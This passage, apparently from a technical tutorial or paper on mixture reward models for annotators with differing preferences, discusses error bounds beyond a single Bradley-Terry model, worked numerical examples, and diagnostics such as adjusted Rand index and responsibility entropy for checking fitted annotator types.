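Here $\rho$ is the smallest share that any type has on any prompt, and $\bar{p}_k(x)$ is the average probability that type $k$ prefers the first of two answers. $H$ is the loss that would remain if the model were given the judge's type and that type's exact choice probabilities. The variance term is the irreducible error.

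The proof works for any predicted probability that depends only on the prompt and the two answers, not just one from a single Bradley-Terry model. So the same bound applies to a mixture's prediction, $\sum_k \eta_k(x)\,p_k$, when the judge's type is not an input.

The bound is also weaker than it looks, because the theorem averages over pairs of answers before it compares the types. If both answers are independent samples from the same language model, as Shen and colleagues assume, then every type prefers the first answer half the time on average, so every $\bar{p}_k(x)$ is 0.5 and the variance term is zero. Leaving out the averaging fixes this and gives a bound that uses the variance of the types' probabilities on each pair.

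In the first section's example, 80% of annotators choose the shorter answer nine times in ten and 20% choose the longer one nine times in ten. The corrected bound gives an irreducible error of at least 0.128. The actual value is 0.248, the difference between the loss of the best prediction without knowing the type (0.573) and with it (0.325). For a new annotator, a single reward function and the mixture both predict the shorter answer with probability 74%. But if the annotator has already chosen the longer answer twice, the mixture assigns the minority type a responsibility of 0.95 for that person and predicts the longer answer with probability 86%.

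Without such information, a mixture can still gain a little by fitting patterns that a single Bradley-Terry model can't. Shirali and colleagues prove that these patterns exist. Suppose half the annotators prefer answer A to B and B to C, with a reward gap of 3 in each pair, and the other half are indifferent. The population then prefers A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% and A to C 75%. In a single reward function, the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two gaps, so its best fit predicts 67%, 67% and 80%. The mixture matches all three percentages, which lowers the average loss by 0.008. Knowing each annotator's type would lower it by another 0.166. The mixture and the single reward function favour the same answer in every pair, so their accuracy is identical.

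A mixture's large gain on new comparisons should therefore come from the annotator's earlier choices, a description of what the user wants, or prompts that predict the judge's type. If none of these is available, the gain more likely comes from a better-trained backbone or a more flexible model.

### Checks on a fitted mixture

A developer can check whether the types are stable by training the mixture again from several random starts. The numbering of the types is arbitrary, so the developer first matches the types between two runs and then counts how many annotators stay in the same type. This raw agreement can be high by chance. If both runs put 90% of annotators in one type and 10% in the other, independent random assignments would agree 82% of the time. The adjusted Rand index, a standard measure of agreement between clusterings, corrects for this. High agreement still doesn't prove that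 the types are separate groups, because EM can split a continuous range of tastes at the same place every time.

The entropy of the responsibilities detects both forms of collapse. Write $H(\cdot)$ for the entropy of a set of weights and compute

$$I = H(\eta) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(\gamma_i)$$

with $\eta$ equal to the average responsibilities. If one type takes everybody, both terms are near zero. If the types are copies, every annotator's responsibilities equal the mixture weights and the terms cancel. Either way $I$ is near zero, whereas five distinct types of equal size would give a value near $\log 5 = 1.61$. Overfitted types can also make responsibilities look decisive, so it is best to compute $I$ from comparisons that were not used to train the reward functions.

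The most informative check compares three ways of predicting held-out choices by the same annotators, using each annotator's own responsibilities, the mixture weights alone, or the responsibilities of another annotator chosen at random. If the annotator's own responsibilities don't give clearly better predictions than the other two, the types contain no useful information about people, however well the mixture fits overall. In the running example, holding out ten choices per annotator gives 20,000 test comparisons, enough to detect a difference of about one percentage point in accuracy. A type with a 5% share has only about 1,000 of them, so the difference would have to be several points to be detectable.
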